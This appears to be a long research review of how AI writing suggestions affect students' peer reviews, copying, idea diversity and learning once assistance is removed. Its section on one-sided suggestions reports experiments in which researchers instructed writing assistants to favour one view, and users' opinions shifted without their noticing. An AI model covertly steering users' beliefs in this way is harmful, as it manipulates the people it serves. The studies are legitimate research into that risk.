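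| Measure | Analysis: unaided | Analysis: complete answer | p | Synthesis: unaided | Synthesis: outline | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.104 | 0.128 | .003 | 0.082 | 0.087 | .582 |
| Structure | 0.035 | 0.061 | .022 | 0.015 | 0.021 | .393 |
| Meaning | 0.670 | 0.707 | .257 | 0.615 | 0.643 | .129 |
| Tone | 0.070 | 0.147 | .002 | 0.011 | 0.036 | .021 |

With both tasks combined, answers written with help were more similar to the AI text than answers written without it in shared words (0.108 compared with 0.093, p = .050), structure (0.042 and 0.025, p = .029) and tone (0.092 and 0.040, p = .004). The difference in meaning (0.676 and 0.642, p = .086) could be chance. Welzel and Vincent call the study exploratory and treat the p-values as descriptive rather than as proof. Of the eight comparisons in the table, only shared words and tone in the analysis task would remain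 significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

These effects are small. If an answer and the AI text each contained 100 different words, the rise from 0.104 to 0.128 would mean sharing about 23 words instead of 19. Scores also varied little from person to person, so nobody can have pasted in the whole AI text. Most of the overlap would have occurred without the AI, because two people writing about Bob's long wait will both use "Bob", "friend" and "twenty years".

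The experiment can't show that an outline influences people less than a complete answer, because the task and the form of help changed together, as Welzel and Vincent acknowledge. A 55-word outline also gives a writer few words to reuse, and a writer can follow all five of its steps without using any of its wording.

People's accounts of their own writing point the same way. After the task with help, 37 of the 47 said they had used the suggestion. Of these, 22 said it gave them direction, and only 10 mentioned its wording. The average ratings in the paper imply that 23 people had the outline and 24 the complete answer. If so, 22 of the 23 said they had used the outline, and 15 of the 24 said they had used the complete answer. The outline group therefore reported more use, even though its measured overlap rose less. Perhaps people who took direction from the outline knew it, while some of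 those who read the complete answer picked up its words and tone without noticing. Welzel and Vincent did not check whether the individuals who reported more reuse had more overlap, so the study doesn't show how well writers judge their own copying.

The participants were paid online volunteers doing a low-stakes task, not a student sample. Students who want a good mark or want to finish quickly might copy more or less than they did.

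Welzel and Vincent built a text editor that shows writers how closely their draft matches the AI output they have consulted. Writers paste that output into the editor, and bars in a side panel show the match as the draft grows. Four university students tried it, each writing three paragraphs on a topic of their choice with any AI tool they wanted to use. One saw a bar jump after pasting something in and found that helpful. Another tried to push the bars down. A third said of the AI, "I could rely more on it from what I'm seeing on the panel."

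The students noticed the bars, but with four people and no comparison group, the trial can't show that they wrote or thought any better. The bars could also encourage students to paraphrase the AI, since that is the quickest way to reduce word overlap. The result would be like Lena's third version, in which the wording is the student's but the point is still the AI's.

### What the logs record when people edit AI text

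Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, had 139 people write a peer review of a business idea with AI suggestions that they could accept with the Tab key. They saved the suggestions, keystrokes and finished reviews, which is nearly everything needed to calculate how much of the AI's wording ended up in the reviews. However, they analysed the material only for gender bias, which did not differ reliably between reviews written with and without suggestions.

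The closest figures come from people who give feedback as part of their job. The Michigan teaching assistants studied by Lu and colleagues edited few of the comments they inserted. In *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026), 117 teachers kept 1,050 of 1,349 AI-written comments (77.8%) unchanged.

The teachers varied widely around their average. Half of them edited fewer than 6% of their comments, while the most active tenth revised about two-thirds. The comments they edited were originally longer than the rest, averaging 48 words, and averaged 41 after editing. A teacher loses nothing by leaving a sound comment alone, but a student does, because the student is writing the review partly to learn.

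The best logs of university students writing with AI come from essays. *NIRVANA* (Jelson, Jang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 77 US college students as they wrote about automation in an editor with ChatGPT built in. This version used GPT-3.5, now an old model. The students could use ChatGPT as much as they liked or not at all, and the researchers asked them to treat the essay as a graded assignment. The essays averaged 382 words. Half the students sent ChatGPT two messages or fewer.

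Jelson and colleagues calculated two figures for each student:

share of own words = (words typed − own words deleted) ÷ words in the final essay

share of own edits = (words typed + all words deleted) ÷ (words typed + all words deleted + words pasted from ChatGPT)

The share of own edits is included because the share of own words can be unfair. Suppose Omar types a 200-word draft, asks ChatGPT to improve it, deletes his draft and pastes in the 250-word result. His share of own words is 0, but his share of own edits is 400 ÷ 650, or 0.62. Another student pastes in 250 words without having written anything and replaces ten of them. That student's share of own words is 10 ÷ 250, or 0.04, slightly higher than Omar's, but the share of own edits is only 20 ÷ 270, or 0.07.

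Sorting the students by these two figures gave four groups:

| Group | Students | Share of own words | Share of own edits | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead Authors | 37 | 0.98 | 0.95 | Wrote the essay themselves, sometimes after asking ChatGPT for ideas |
| Collaborators | 15 | 0.53 | 0.62 | Mixed their own text with pasted text |
| Drafters | 11 | 0.09 | 0.64 | Wrote a draft, then replaced it with ChatGPT's version |
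| Vibe Writers | 14 | 0.01 | 0.06 | Pasted in an essay and barely touched it |

Students therefore tended to keep either almost none of ChatGPT's wording or almost all of it. The first group, the Lead Authors, made up 48% of the sample. Jelson and colleagues find this reassuring and say that most students handed in essays made up largely of their own text, but 48% is not a majority, and a third of the students (the Drafters and Vibe Writers) handed in essays that were on average more than 90% ChatGPT's wording. The only reward was a one-in-five chance of a $10 gift card, so students with little reason to try may have pasted more than they would for a real grade. On real assignments, rules and the risk of being caught could reduce copying further, while deadlines could increase it.

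Replays of individual sessions showed influence from ChatGPT that the figures don't capture. One Lead Author pasted the assignment into ChatGPT, took ideas from the answer and then wrote the whole essay themselves, so nearly all the words counted as the student's own. One Collaborator started from a ChatGPT essay, kept its position and adjusted the style. By the figures, this student was a balanced co-writer, but Jelson and colleagues judged that ChatGPT was the main author.

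Learners of English as a foreign language also kept most of the AI's wording. In 39 compositions analysed in *Product vs. Process* (2025), AI text made up between 52.8% and 99.7% of the words, with a median of 89.5%. The writers had inserted their own words in a median of five places per composition. *Exploring EFL Secondary Students' AI-generated Text Editing While Composition Writing* (2025) sorts secondary school pupils' edits by whether they replaced the AI's words with their own or the reverse, a difference that a simple count of edits would miss.

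Edit counts are also hard to compare between studies because studies count edits in different units. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) uses 869 logs of writers revising AI-written abstracts, which contain 236,033 edits, or about 270 per session. That is far more than five, but these are edits to single characters, and the writers had an incentive to revise.

### Whether rewriting goes with better work

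There is little evidence that students who rewrite more produce better essays. Jelson and colleagues did not mark the essays, so their results don't show which group argued better. They found that Lead Authors felt a stronger sense of ownership than Collaborators and Vibe Writers, and that Lead Authors' essays scored as easier to read on a formula based on sentence length and word difficulty.

In *Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 49 undergraduates in a first-year writing course a tool called VISAR for a week, after the students had drafted an argumentative essay. VISAR can regenerate the draft as new AI text, suggest evidence, raise counterarguments and point out weak logic. It also shows the argument as a diagram that students can rearrange. An experienced English teacher scored 37 of the essays without using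 the logs.

Students who more often regenerated their drafts had weaker essays. After controlling for use of the other features, each standard deviation increase in regeneration was associated with a main-claim score about 0.9 points lower (the average was 3.9). Scores for evidence, reasoning and argument development were also lower. Students who more often asked for evidence, counterarguments and weak points had clearer claims and better evidence.

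This fits the idea that asking for new text replaces thinking while asking for objections prompts it. But students may also have pressed the regenerate button more because their drafts were weak, and the analysis did not adjust for the quality of the first draft. Use of the tool was also very uneven (an average of 23 actions per session, with a standard deviation of 37), so a few heavy users could have a large effect on a sample of 37 essays. The logs also record requests for new text, not how much of it students kept.

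An experiment could show whether rewriting AI suggestions improves students' work. It would randomly assign some students to put every suggestion they accept into their own words, and the marker wouldn't know which students had done so. Without random assignment, a link between rewriting and quality may only mean that stronger writers rewrite more.

### Borrowing phrases as a way to learn

There is a good argument that keeping the AI's words often isn't a bad sign, so a high count doesn't necessarily show over-reliance. People learn to write reviews, lab reports and emails partly by picking up phrases that others use, such as "the conclusion is too strong because", and teachers hand out model texts and sentence starters for this purpose. Students writing in a second language need such phrases most. Writing researchers call it "patchwriting" when a learner stitches together a source's phrases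 with small changes, and many of them see it as a step towards fluency. If they are right, teachers should expect high overlap in a student's first review.

Some students use AI for words rather than ideas. *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025) describes seven students who supplied an idea and asked for a sentence or paragraph that expressed it. One had the start of a sentence and told ChatGPT, "I don't know how to finish it". Another pasted in an unfinished sentence, got back a whole essay and kept one sentence of it. Some of the teaching assistants studied by Mahinpei and colleagues used AI drafts in the same way.

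The argument works better for some parts of a sentence than for others. A student who borrows "The conclusion is too strong because", a frame that fits hundreds of essays, still has to read the essay to complete it. "The essay gives no figures for streets without bike lanes" is a judgement about one essay. A sentence starter on a handout leaves that judgement to the student, whereas an AI suggestion usually includes it. Lena could learn the frame from either, but she practises finding the problem only when she uses the handout.

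University writing tutors have a stricter tradition of leaving the writing to the student. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (Liu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes how US writing centres, which offer one-to-one help, began by cleaning up papers and later moved to asking questions. Six of the ten tutors interviewed stressed keeping the student's own voice. The team's prototype, Writor, therefore discusses a draft without producing text to copy. Thirty instructors, tutors and AI researchers judged its approach to be as good as that of ordinary chatbots or better, with the strongest support from educators who were sceptical of AI. The review did not measure whether students learn more when they have nothing to copy. *In the age of AI*, from Chalmers University of Technology, reports on a study of doctoral students who take a middle course, writing with AI and relying on feedback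 from peers to keep the voice of their discipline.

To tell whether a student has learned a suggested phrase or only pasted it, researchers have to look at the student's later writing. Suppose Lena is reviewing an essay in October and accepts the AI's suggestion "the conclusion is too strong because". If she has learned the phrase, she should be able to use it without the tool in December, when she reviews a different essay whose conclusion really is too strong. But finding the phrase in her December review wouldn't be enough to show that she learned it from the AI, because she may have known it already or picked it up from a classmate.

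Researchers could avoid that problem by randomising the wording. The tool could offer half the class "the conclusion is too strong because" and the other half "the evidence does not support the claim that", in the same situations. If students later favour the wording the tool gave them, they learned it from the tool. Researchers would also have to check whether students use it correctly, and look at second-language writers separately, since PsyPost's *How college students actually use AI for their writing assignments* reports that non-native speakers of English use AI differently from their classmates. Researchers can't answer the question from existing logs, because Jelson and colleagues recorded only one essay per student and Yang and colleagues only one week per class.

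## Whether suggestions replace students' own ideas

AI suggestions can help students find ideas or put them into words. For example, a student might tell a classmate that an essay's conclusion is too strong because the essay gives no figures for streets without bike lanes. AI could help her word that criticism after she has noticed the problem, or it could point out the problem for her. Pointing out the problem is more likely to displace an idea she would have had on her own.

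A text suggestion often supplies both wording and an idea. If Lena had already noticed the missing figures when the tool finished her sentence, it only saved her typing. If she just had a feeling that the essay claimed too much, the tool found the problem for her. Both cases appear in a log as the same press of the Tab key.

Even when writers supply the ideas, they seldom change what the AI writes from them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their views on political propositions and listed their reasons as bullet points. They then received an AI-written paragraph and were told to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor. Participants knew what they thought before they saw the AI's version, so some paragraphs may have needed no changes. But a student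 who accepts a polished review as readily would also accept any reasons the AI had added or left out.

Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy*, split Korean undergraduates into four groups, which used ChatGPT for ideas, for text, for both or for neither. Each student wrote two argumentative essays, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Comparing these groups could show which kind of help displaces students' own ideas, but the team did not examine the ideas in the essays. They measured writing self-efficacy, a student's confidence in their own writing, on a scale from 0 to 100.

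| ChatGPT helped with | Students | Average confidence | Change from first essay to second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and text | 4 | 82.2 | +0.5 |
| Ideas only | 2 | 80.1 | +11.1 |
| Text only | 5 | 76.6 | −5.7 |
| Neither | 2 | 61.8 | +1.3 |

With 13 students, the differences between groups could easily be chance, and Song and colleagues present the study as a pilot. One student, who usually wrote with AI, accounts for much of the low score in the group without it. The rise in the ideas-only group comes mainly from one of its two members. The chat logs are more useful. Most students in the text-only group pasted in a complete draft and asked for an overall revision, and ChatGPT corrected the structure as well as the sentences, so the experiment did not fully separate help with ideas from help with text, as it was designed to do.

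### How a suggestion displaces ideas or prompts them

People writing an opinion normally start by searching their memory for things to say. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to that search when an AI keeps suggesting sentences. Nineteen adults in the US and UK wrote about whether social media is good for society, using an assistant that suggested text whenever they paused for a second or two. The researchers had instructed it to favour one side. Afterwards, each person watched a replay of their session and described what they had been thinking.

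Suggestions often appeared before writers had formed their own ideas. One participant would stop to compose the next thought, see a sentence appear and start reading it instead. Another said the AI took one second to produce something a person would need time to think of.

Suggestions could also influence what people wrote next. People who rewrote a suggestion often kept its central claim. Some who rejected one went on to argue against it, so they were still writing about a topic the AI had introduced.

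People tended to stop looking for anything better once a suggestion seemed acceptable, asking themselves whether they agreed with it rather than what they most wanted to say. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news, mental health and harassment because the suggestions "weren't wrong".

Other participants gained ideas from the suggestions. One said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without them. Another accepted a bland sentence about social media connecting people, felt it needed explaining, and added a personal experience. A reviewer might likewise accept "the evidence is thin" and then go back to the essay to work out which evidence is missing. The interviews can't show whether people gained more ideas than they lost.

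Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs from 1,291 people who had written on the same question in an earlier experiment, 462 of them without AI. They sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as loneliness and mental health. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were about four times as high, and the odds that the writer typed something on it without the AI's words were 1.65 times as high. If 10% of writers would raise a topic without seeing a suggestion on it, these increases would bring the share to about 31% for the whole essay and 15% for text without the AI's words.

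Part of this link may exist because writers' topics influenced the suggestions. The assistant continued whatever the writer had typed, so someone who began with loneliness would have seen more suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the groups avoids this problem. Writers with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without AI did, while writers with the favourable assistant devoted more to global connections. Both AI groups seemed to cover a narrower range of topics than the group without AI, but this would be expected from assistants with one-sided instructions.

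*Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI suggestions displace fewer ideas when they arrive later. The study asked 60 online participants to think of arguments for a claim about health. Half could ask GPT-4 for ideas from the start, while the others first had to write down at least three of their own. People who had the AI from the start submitted fewer ideas, an average of 3.9 compared with 5.6, though that difference could be due to chance (p = .063). Their ideas were also more similar to the AI's, with a similarity score of 0.90 compared with 0.65 (p = .006).

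The similarity score may partly reflect how many AI ideas people asked for. Qin and colleagues compared each of a person's ideas with every AI idea the person had received, then combined the results in a way that gives longer lists higher scores. An idea with a similarity of 0.3 to each AI idea would score 0.6 against a list of four and 0.9 against a list of nine. People who had the AI from the start may have collected longer lists. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it shows the effect of the order but not whether either group had fewer ideas than people working alone.

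### What changed in students' reviews

The Dutch graduate course described earlier gives the most direct evidence on what students write in peer reviews when they use AI. In a study from the collection by Greisel and colleagues, Noroozi, Haddadian and colleagues split 100 reviews by 50 students into separate comments and coded each comment for eight features, such as whether it explained a problem or suggested an improvement. They also separated high-level comments, on argument, structure and justification, from low-level comments, on language and flow.

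Students who had used AI for reviewing made more suggestions on high-level issues. On low-level issues, they gave less praise to soften criticism, such as "your style is lively, but". Students had used AI to find problems, explain the criteria, suggest improvements or balance the tone. Only asking for suggestions was associated with a matching change in the reviews, with those students making more suggestions on high-level issues.

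Most teachers want to see more suggestions about the argument, but the increase could also come from the AI supplying the points. The study counts suggestions without tracing their source, so it can't distinguish a student who added two AI suggestions to three of her own from one who pasted in five and stopped reading. The loss of softening praise is a small case of displacement if students would otherwise have written it, but AI users may have been blunter reviewers to begin with.

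The students chose whether to use AI, and those who did tended to have less confidence in their ability. Coding eight features at two levels also allows 16 comparisons, so one of the two differences could easily be due to chance. The collection reports only "p < .05" for each, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence for them is.

AI can also remove points without supplying any, as may have happened at Aarhus, where students with a coach asked classmates fewer reflective questions.

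### The experiment on gender bias

Unlike the Dutch study, the 231-student experiment by Wambsganss and colleagues had a group without support. The researchers tested whether gender bias in language models carries over into students' peer reviews. The team recruited 179 of the participants online and had them all review the same business model in German, covering its strengths, weaknesses and possible improvements. Forty wrote without suggestions. Another 50 had suggestions from GPT-2 and 44 from GPT-3, both fine-tuned on student reviews, and 45 had suggestions from GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning. The other 52 participants, students in a university course, reviewed one another's business models with advice from an older kind of program. They are a weaker comparison because they had a different task and the team did not assign them at random.

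The main measure looks at which words appear within ten words of male terms and of female terms:

bias of a word = log(its frequency near male terms ÷ its frequency near female terms)

A score of zero means the word appears equally often near both. The average score was 0.065 for reviews written without suggestions, −0.099 with GPT-2, 0.115 with GPT-3 and −0.058 with GPT-3.5. None of the differences was statistically significant.

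This null result does not rule out a modest effect. Scores varied widely from review to review, with standard deviations of about 0.5. With 40 to 50 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 or more, and the gaps between the groups were all smaller than that.

The suggestions also contained almost no gender bias for students to pick up. GPT-2's internal representations of words linked careers much more closely with male names than with female ones, but the sentences it suggested for this task scored close to zero for bias. Wambsganss and colleagues chose a business model about ski instruction because a real course used it, and they acknowledge that gender was unlikely to matter much there. A case about doctors and nurses might have turned out differently, especially in German, where the words for male and female doctors differ.

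In the experiment, nearly unbiased suggestions on a neutral topic did not make reviews measurably more biased. The experiment did not test whether biased suggestions would. It also does not show whether the suggestions changed what the reviewers criticised, since two reviews can have the same gender score and make entirely different points.

### When the suggestions take a side

Suggestions that favour one side can change what people write and what they say they believe. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes the earlier experiment whose logs Bhat and colleagues used. More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to agree with that side in their paragraph, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

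*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covered the experiments' publication in March 2026. In a survey after the task, participants' attitudes had moved towards the AI's position. The effect was stronger than when people saw the same suggestions as plain text, so seeing them while writing seems to matter. Most participants did not notice the bias or its influence, and warning them about it before or afterwards did not help.

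Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that users' views shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words. A log of accepted suggestions would record these people as not having used the AI.

The gender-bias experiment is consistent with these findings because its suggestions for the ski-instruction review had no measurable gender bias, whereas in the opinion studies, researchers deliberately gave the assistants a strong view. An ordinary chatbot that helps with a peer review probably has no strong view about a classmate's essay either, but it may still favour some kinds of criticism over others.

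Researchers' peer reviews show signs that AI suggestions can displace people's own ideas. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) compares reviews for ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that showed signs of AI help with reviews that did not. Apart from summarising the paper, both groups wrote most about clarity and soundness, but the third most common topic was originality in reviews without AI help and substance in reviews with it. Reviewers with AI help mentioned originality noticeably less. People who care less about originality may be more likely to use AI, so the AI need not have caused the difference. If it did, students using similar tools might stop asking whether a classmate's argument is new or interesting without meaning to.

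### Fuller reviews with fewer points between them

AI can give each student more ideas while leaving the class as a whole with fewer different ones. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes three earlier studies that found this kind of similarity in other tasks. Doshi and Hauser found that people who received AI story ideas wrote better stories, but the stories were more alike. Anderson and colleagues found that people who brainstormed with a language model felt more productive, but as a group they produced more similar ideas. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays by different people were less diverse when they wrote with a model trained to follow instructions.

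The same could happen in peer review. Suppose Lena, Omar and a third student, Ana, all review the bike-lane essay. Working alone, each raises four points. Now suppose a tool offers all three the same four suggestions, and each student accepts them all, adds one point of their own and stops.

| Reviewer | Points raised alone | Points raised with shared suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Lena | No figures for other streets; the drop may be chance; figures have no source; nothing on how serious the injuries were | The four suggestions; the drop may be chance |
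| Omar | No figures for other streets; only one year of data; introduction states no argument; number of cyclists may have changed | The four suggestions; number of cyclists may have changed |
| Ana | The drop may be chance; accidents may have moved to other streets; police may have changed how they record injuries; the winter was mild | The four suggestions; police may have changed how they record injuries |

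The four suggestions are that the essay has no figures for other streets, only one year of data, no source for its figures and no argument in its introduction. Each review now has five points instead of four, so a teacher who reads them one at a time will see an improvement, but the three reviews together make seven distinct points instead of ten. Omar keeps every point and gains one. Ana, who had the most unusual points, drops three of them.

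The essay's author may not mind. Three classmates now agree that the essay needs figures for other streets, and their agreement is hard to ignore. The objection about the mild winter may have been weak anyway. But nobody tells the author that accidents may have moved to other streets, which could overturn the conclusion.

*Twice-Told Critiques* measures this kind of repetition with an overlap score for each pair of reviews:

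overlap = problems that both reviews raise ÷ problems in the review that raises fewer

Without suggestions, Lena and Omar share one point out of four, Lena and Ana also share one out of four, and Omar and Ana share none, so the average overlap is 17%. With suggestions, every pair shares four points out of five, so the average is 80%.

Reviews for ICLR have changed in the same direction, though by much less. Reviews for the 2027 conference raised slightly more problems each than reviews for 2026 (7.3 compared with 7.2). But three reviews of the same paper together raised 19.0 distinct problems, down from 19.9, and the third review added 5.46 problems that the first two had not raised, down from 6.12. The average overlap between reviews rose from 12.0% to 21.3%.

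AI probably accounts for some of this. When a detector flagged two reviews of the same paper as AI text, they overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two it did not flag. But overlap also rose among pairs of unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some reviewers may have put an AI's points into their own words, or something else may have changed. The reviewers were experts judging whether to publish a paper, not students learning to review.

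The example of Lena, Omar and Ana assumes that everyone gets the same suggestions. Students who use their own chatbots will get different ones, and a tool that continues a student's sentence will respond to what that student wrote. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) raises the possibility that several assistants with different roles would expose writers to a wider range of ideas than one general assistant. Switching to another company's model may not be enough to widen that range. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that two different AI models' criticisms of papers from Nature-family journals matched 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers' criticisms.

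### Measures that can miss the loss

Some measures of diversity would miss what happened to Ana's points. Qin and colleagues calculated how varied each person's ideas were, as one minus the average similarity between pairs of ideas on that person's list, and found no reliable difference between people who used AI early and those who used it late. In the bike-lane example, each student's list is still varied by this measure, because the four suggestions concern different things. The repetition is visible only when someone compares the students' lists with one another.

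Comparing whole reviews for similarity doesn't separate the points they make from their style. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) uses this method on 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026. Reviews written entirely by AI had an average similarity of 0.486 to one another, compared with 0.467 for the rest. It compared reviews of different papers, so it picks up shared habits of wording and emphasis, not whether two reviewers found the same fault in the same paper.

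Measures of how much essays vary can also mislead. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rewrite 1,375 student essays under three instructions. The rewritten essays were better, and the variance in how they tied their parts together fell by 70% to 78%. But they varied more in the range of perspectives they offered, and specific instructions about the argument made its depth vary more too. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that whether AI makes essays more alike depends on how people use it.

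That may be right, but no student chose or judged any of the changes in this study. Variance also measures how far apart the essays' scores are, not whether the essays make different points. If the AI added the same counterargument to half of the essays and left the rest unchanged, the scores could spread out while the essays became more alike.

Counting the new ideas that each additional text contributes avoids these problems. Inoshita and colleagues describe a study by Moon and colleagues of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human-written essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. The figure for a third ICLR review also measures what one more text adds. A teacher could do the same with a class by counting the new points that a third review of an essay adds to the first two.

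### What a direct test would count

No published experiment appears to have counted the distinct points in student peer reviews written with and without AI suggestions. A direct test would have several students review each essay, with random assignment deciding whether all of an essay's reviewers get suggestions or none do. Reviewers should be grouped this way because a loss of distinct points appears only when their reviews are compared.

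Researchers would list the points in each review and mark which are correct and which matter. Without these marks, a tool that replaced three weak objections with one sound one would look harmful, and a tool that added false criticisms would look helpful. They would compare the number of distinct points across equal numbers of reviews, since four reviews nearly always contain more than three. They would also need a record of the suggestions each student saw, including those the student rejected, because people who accept no suggestions can still be influenced by them.

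If students listed their own points before seeing the tool, researchers could see which ones they later drop. But writing the points down first may itself make students less likely to drop them. Comparing students who use the tool with a group that doesn't avoids this problem, but it shows only what students lose on average, not which points a particular student would have made.

Matching points by hand is slow. *Twice-Told Critiques* used a language model to list the problems in each review and then group the ones that matched. In one set of reviews, the model's list at least partly covered 96.7% of the criticisms that people had marked. The count of distinct points depends on the grouping, which was checked only against other language models. Two people could do the grouping by hand for a single class.

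Two existing experiments already provide much of the data for such a test. Wambsganss and colleagues have 40 unaided reviews and 139 reviews written with suggestions, all of the same business model. Researchers could repeatedly draw three reviews from each group and count the distinct points, though the results would apply to language models much weaker than today's.

Greisel, Hornstein and Kollar's experiment with trainee teachers used a newer model, GPT-4o. Reviewers drafted their feedback before some of them saw the AI's feedback on the same work. Comparing the drafts with the final versions would show which points reviewers kept, added and dropped. Because all reviewers wrote a draft first, the experiment could not show what happens when students see the AI's points before forming their own.

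## How students perform when the AI is taken away

When a student's review of an essay is full of an AI's points, researchers can't tell from it whether the student could still find the faults in an essay alone. They can test this by taking the AI away, but the results are easy to misread.

### What a withdrawal test has to compare

A withdrawal test needs three average scores for the same task in the same weeks. A is the score of students who still have the tool. W is the score of students who practised with the tool and then lost it. N is the score of the never-assisted group. If chance decides who goes into which group, two differences are informative:

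A − W = how much the tool was adding to the students' work

W − N = how much better or worse students do alone after practising with the tool than after practising without it

Suppose a course marks reviews out of 100. Students who still have the AI average 80, and students who have just lost it average 60. The table shows three possible averages for students who never had it.

| Never-assisted score (N) | A − W | W − N | Effect of practising with the tool |
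|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | +10 | Students learned more than they would have alone |
| 60 | 20 | 0 | Students learned as much as they would have alone |
| 70 | 20 | −10 | Students learned less than they would have alone |

The scores are evidence of dependence only if students who never had the tool score 70, which is more than the 60 that assisted students score once it is removed. A teacher can't use the 20-point drop to work out which row describes her course, because the drop is the same in every row. Comparing students while the tool is switched on doesn't help either, because the assisted students' score of 80 is higher than all three never-assisted scores (50, 60 and 70).

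Even the bottom row doesn't mean the tool made anyone worse. If all the students scored 45 before the course, those with the tool improved by 15 points and the others by 25. To show that a tool weakened a skill students already had, researchers also need a score from before the practice, and W has to be lower than that earlier score.

### The RiPPLE experiment

Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of AI assistance on student agency*, tested how students performed at peer review after AI assistance was taken away. The experiment involved 1,625 students in 10 courses on RiPPLE, a platform where students review one another's study materials. It took place in the second semester of 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

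The AI was a simple feedback coach that wrote no text for the students. It used rules to detect whether a review contained a suggestion, measured how similar texts were in meaning, and compared each review with the student's earlier ones. If a review seemed too general or thin, the platform prompted the student to improve it. Suppose Lena reviews a classmate's practice question with "Great question, very clear", which she also wrote last week. A checker like this can detect that she has suggested nothing and is repeating herself, but not whether the practice question has the wrong answer marked as correct.

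Every student got these prompts for the first four weeks. The researchers then randomly divided the students into four groups for another four weeks. One group kept the prompts, and another lost them. A third got a checklist for monitoring their own reviews, along with written guidelines, instead of the prompts. The last group had both the prompts and the checklist. During the second four weeks, the students wrote 11,243 reviews of 3,573 pieces of study material, about seven reviews per student.

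PsyPost's account of the study gives the direction of the results for students who lost the prompts and got nothing in return:

| Measure | Compared with students who kept the prompts |
|---|---|
| Reviews that the platform flagged as needing revision | More |
| Similarity to the reviewer's own earlier comments | Higher, so the reviews were more repetitive |
| Relevance to the material under review | Lower |
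| Length | Shorter |
| Time spent writing | Not significantly different |

The researchers also counted how many other reviewers liked each review. This was the only measure based on people's judgments, and PsyPost does not report the result.

Several of these measures cover the same things the AI was checking. Students who kept the prompts were reminded not to be vague or repetitive, and the researchers then scored the reviews for vagueness and repetition. Some gap between the groups was almost inevitable, just as people with a spelling checker make fewer spelling mistakes. The results do show that four weeks of reminders did not build a habit that lasted once the reminders stopped.

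Darvishi and colleagues conclude that students tended to rely on the AI rather than learn from it. Testing that conclusion requires a group that never had AI help, but all the students had prompts in the first four weeks, and the group the researchers call the control kept the AI after that. The experiment therefore can't show whether students who lost the prompts ended up behind, level with, or ahead of students who never had them. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) adds that Darvishi and colleagues did not directly measure the loss of agency in their title, but inferred it from the quality of the reviews.

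A fifth group with no prompts in any of the eight weeks would have provided the missing score. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups requires about 400 people in each (roughly 16 ÷ 0.2²). The existing groups had about that many students each if they were equal in size, so adding a fifth would have been feasible.

Accounts of the checklist results differ. PsyPost describes the reviews written with a checklist alone as similarly poor to those written with no help. Darvishi and colleagues write in their abstract that the checklist could help fill the gap but was less effective than the AI. A passage from the paper on the University of Virginia's teaching resource page *Impact of AI Assistance on Student Agency* also puts prompts first, the checklist second and no help last. The researchers' own account deserves more weight than a news summary.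 The group with both prompts and a checklist had the highest average, but it was not significantly higher than that of the group with prompts alone.

If the checklist did close part of the gap, some students probably knew how to write a better review and needed a reminder, because a checklist question like "Have you suggested an improvement?" can't teach a student a skill she lacks. The drop would then come partly from habit or motivation, which a teacher can deal with more easily than a missing skill.

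### Practising with AI and doing better without it

Some experiments include a group that never had AI help, and two of them found that people who had practised with AI did better than that group. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, tested this on cover letters. Their participants were adults recruited through Prolific, with an average age of 36 in the main experiment, not university students.

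In that experiment, 2,238 people rewrote a badly written letter as a pretest. They then read a lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making a text easy to navigate. One randomly chosen group practised on another letter with an AI tool that rewrote it according to the principles. A second group rewrote the same letter without AI, and a third did no practice. Everyone then had seven minutes to improve a new letter without AI, in an editor that restricted copying and pasting. The next day, 87% came back for a similar test.

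People who had practised with AI wrote better letters than people who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations on the first test and 0.41 a day later. They had also practised for less time, 3.7 minutes compared with 4.2, and pressed about a quarter as many keys. Of 150 other people who saw the study's design and guessed the outcome, 65% expected people to learn more by practising alone.

The researchers suspected that people learned from the AI's examples, and tested this on another 2,003 people. This time, one group only saw a letter the AI had rewritten, which they could not edit. On the unaided test, this group did as well as people who had used the tool and 0.37 standard deviations better than people who had practised alone. They had spent over two minutes less than the people who used the tool.

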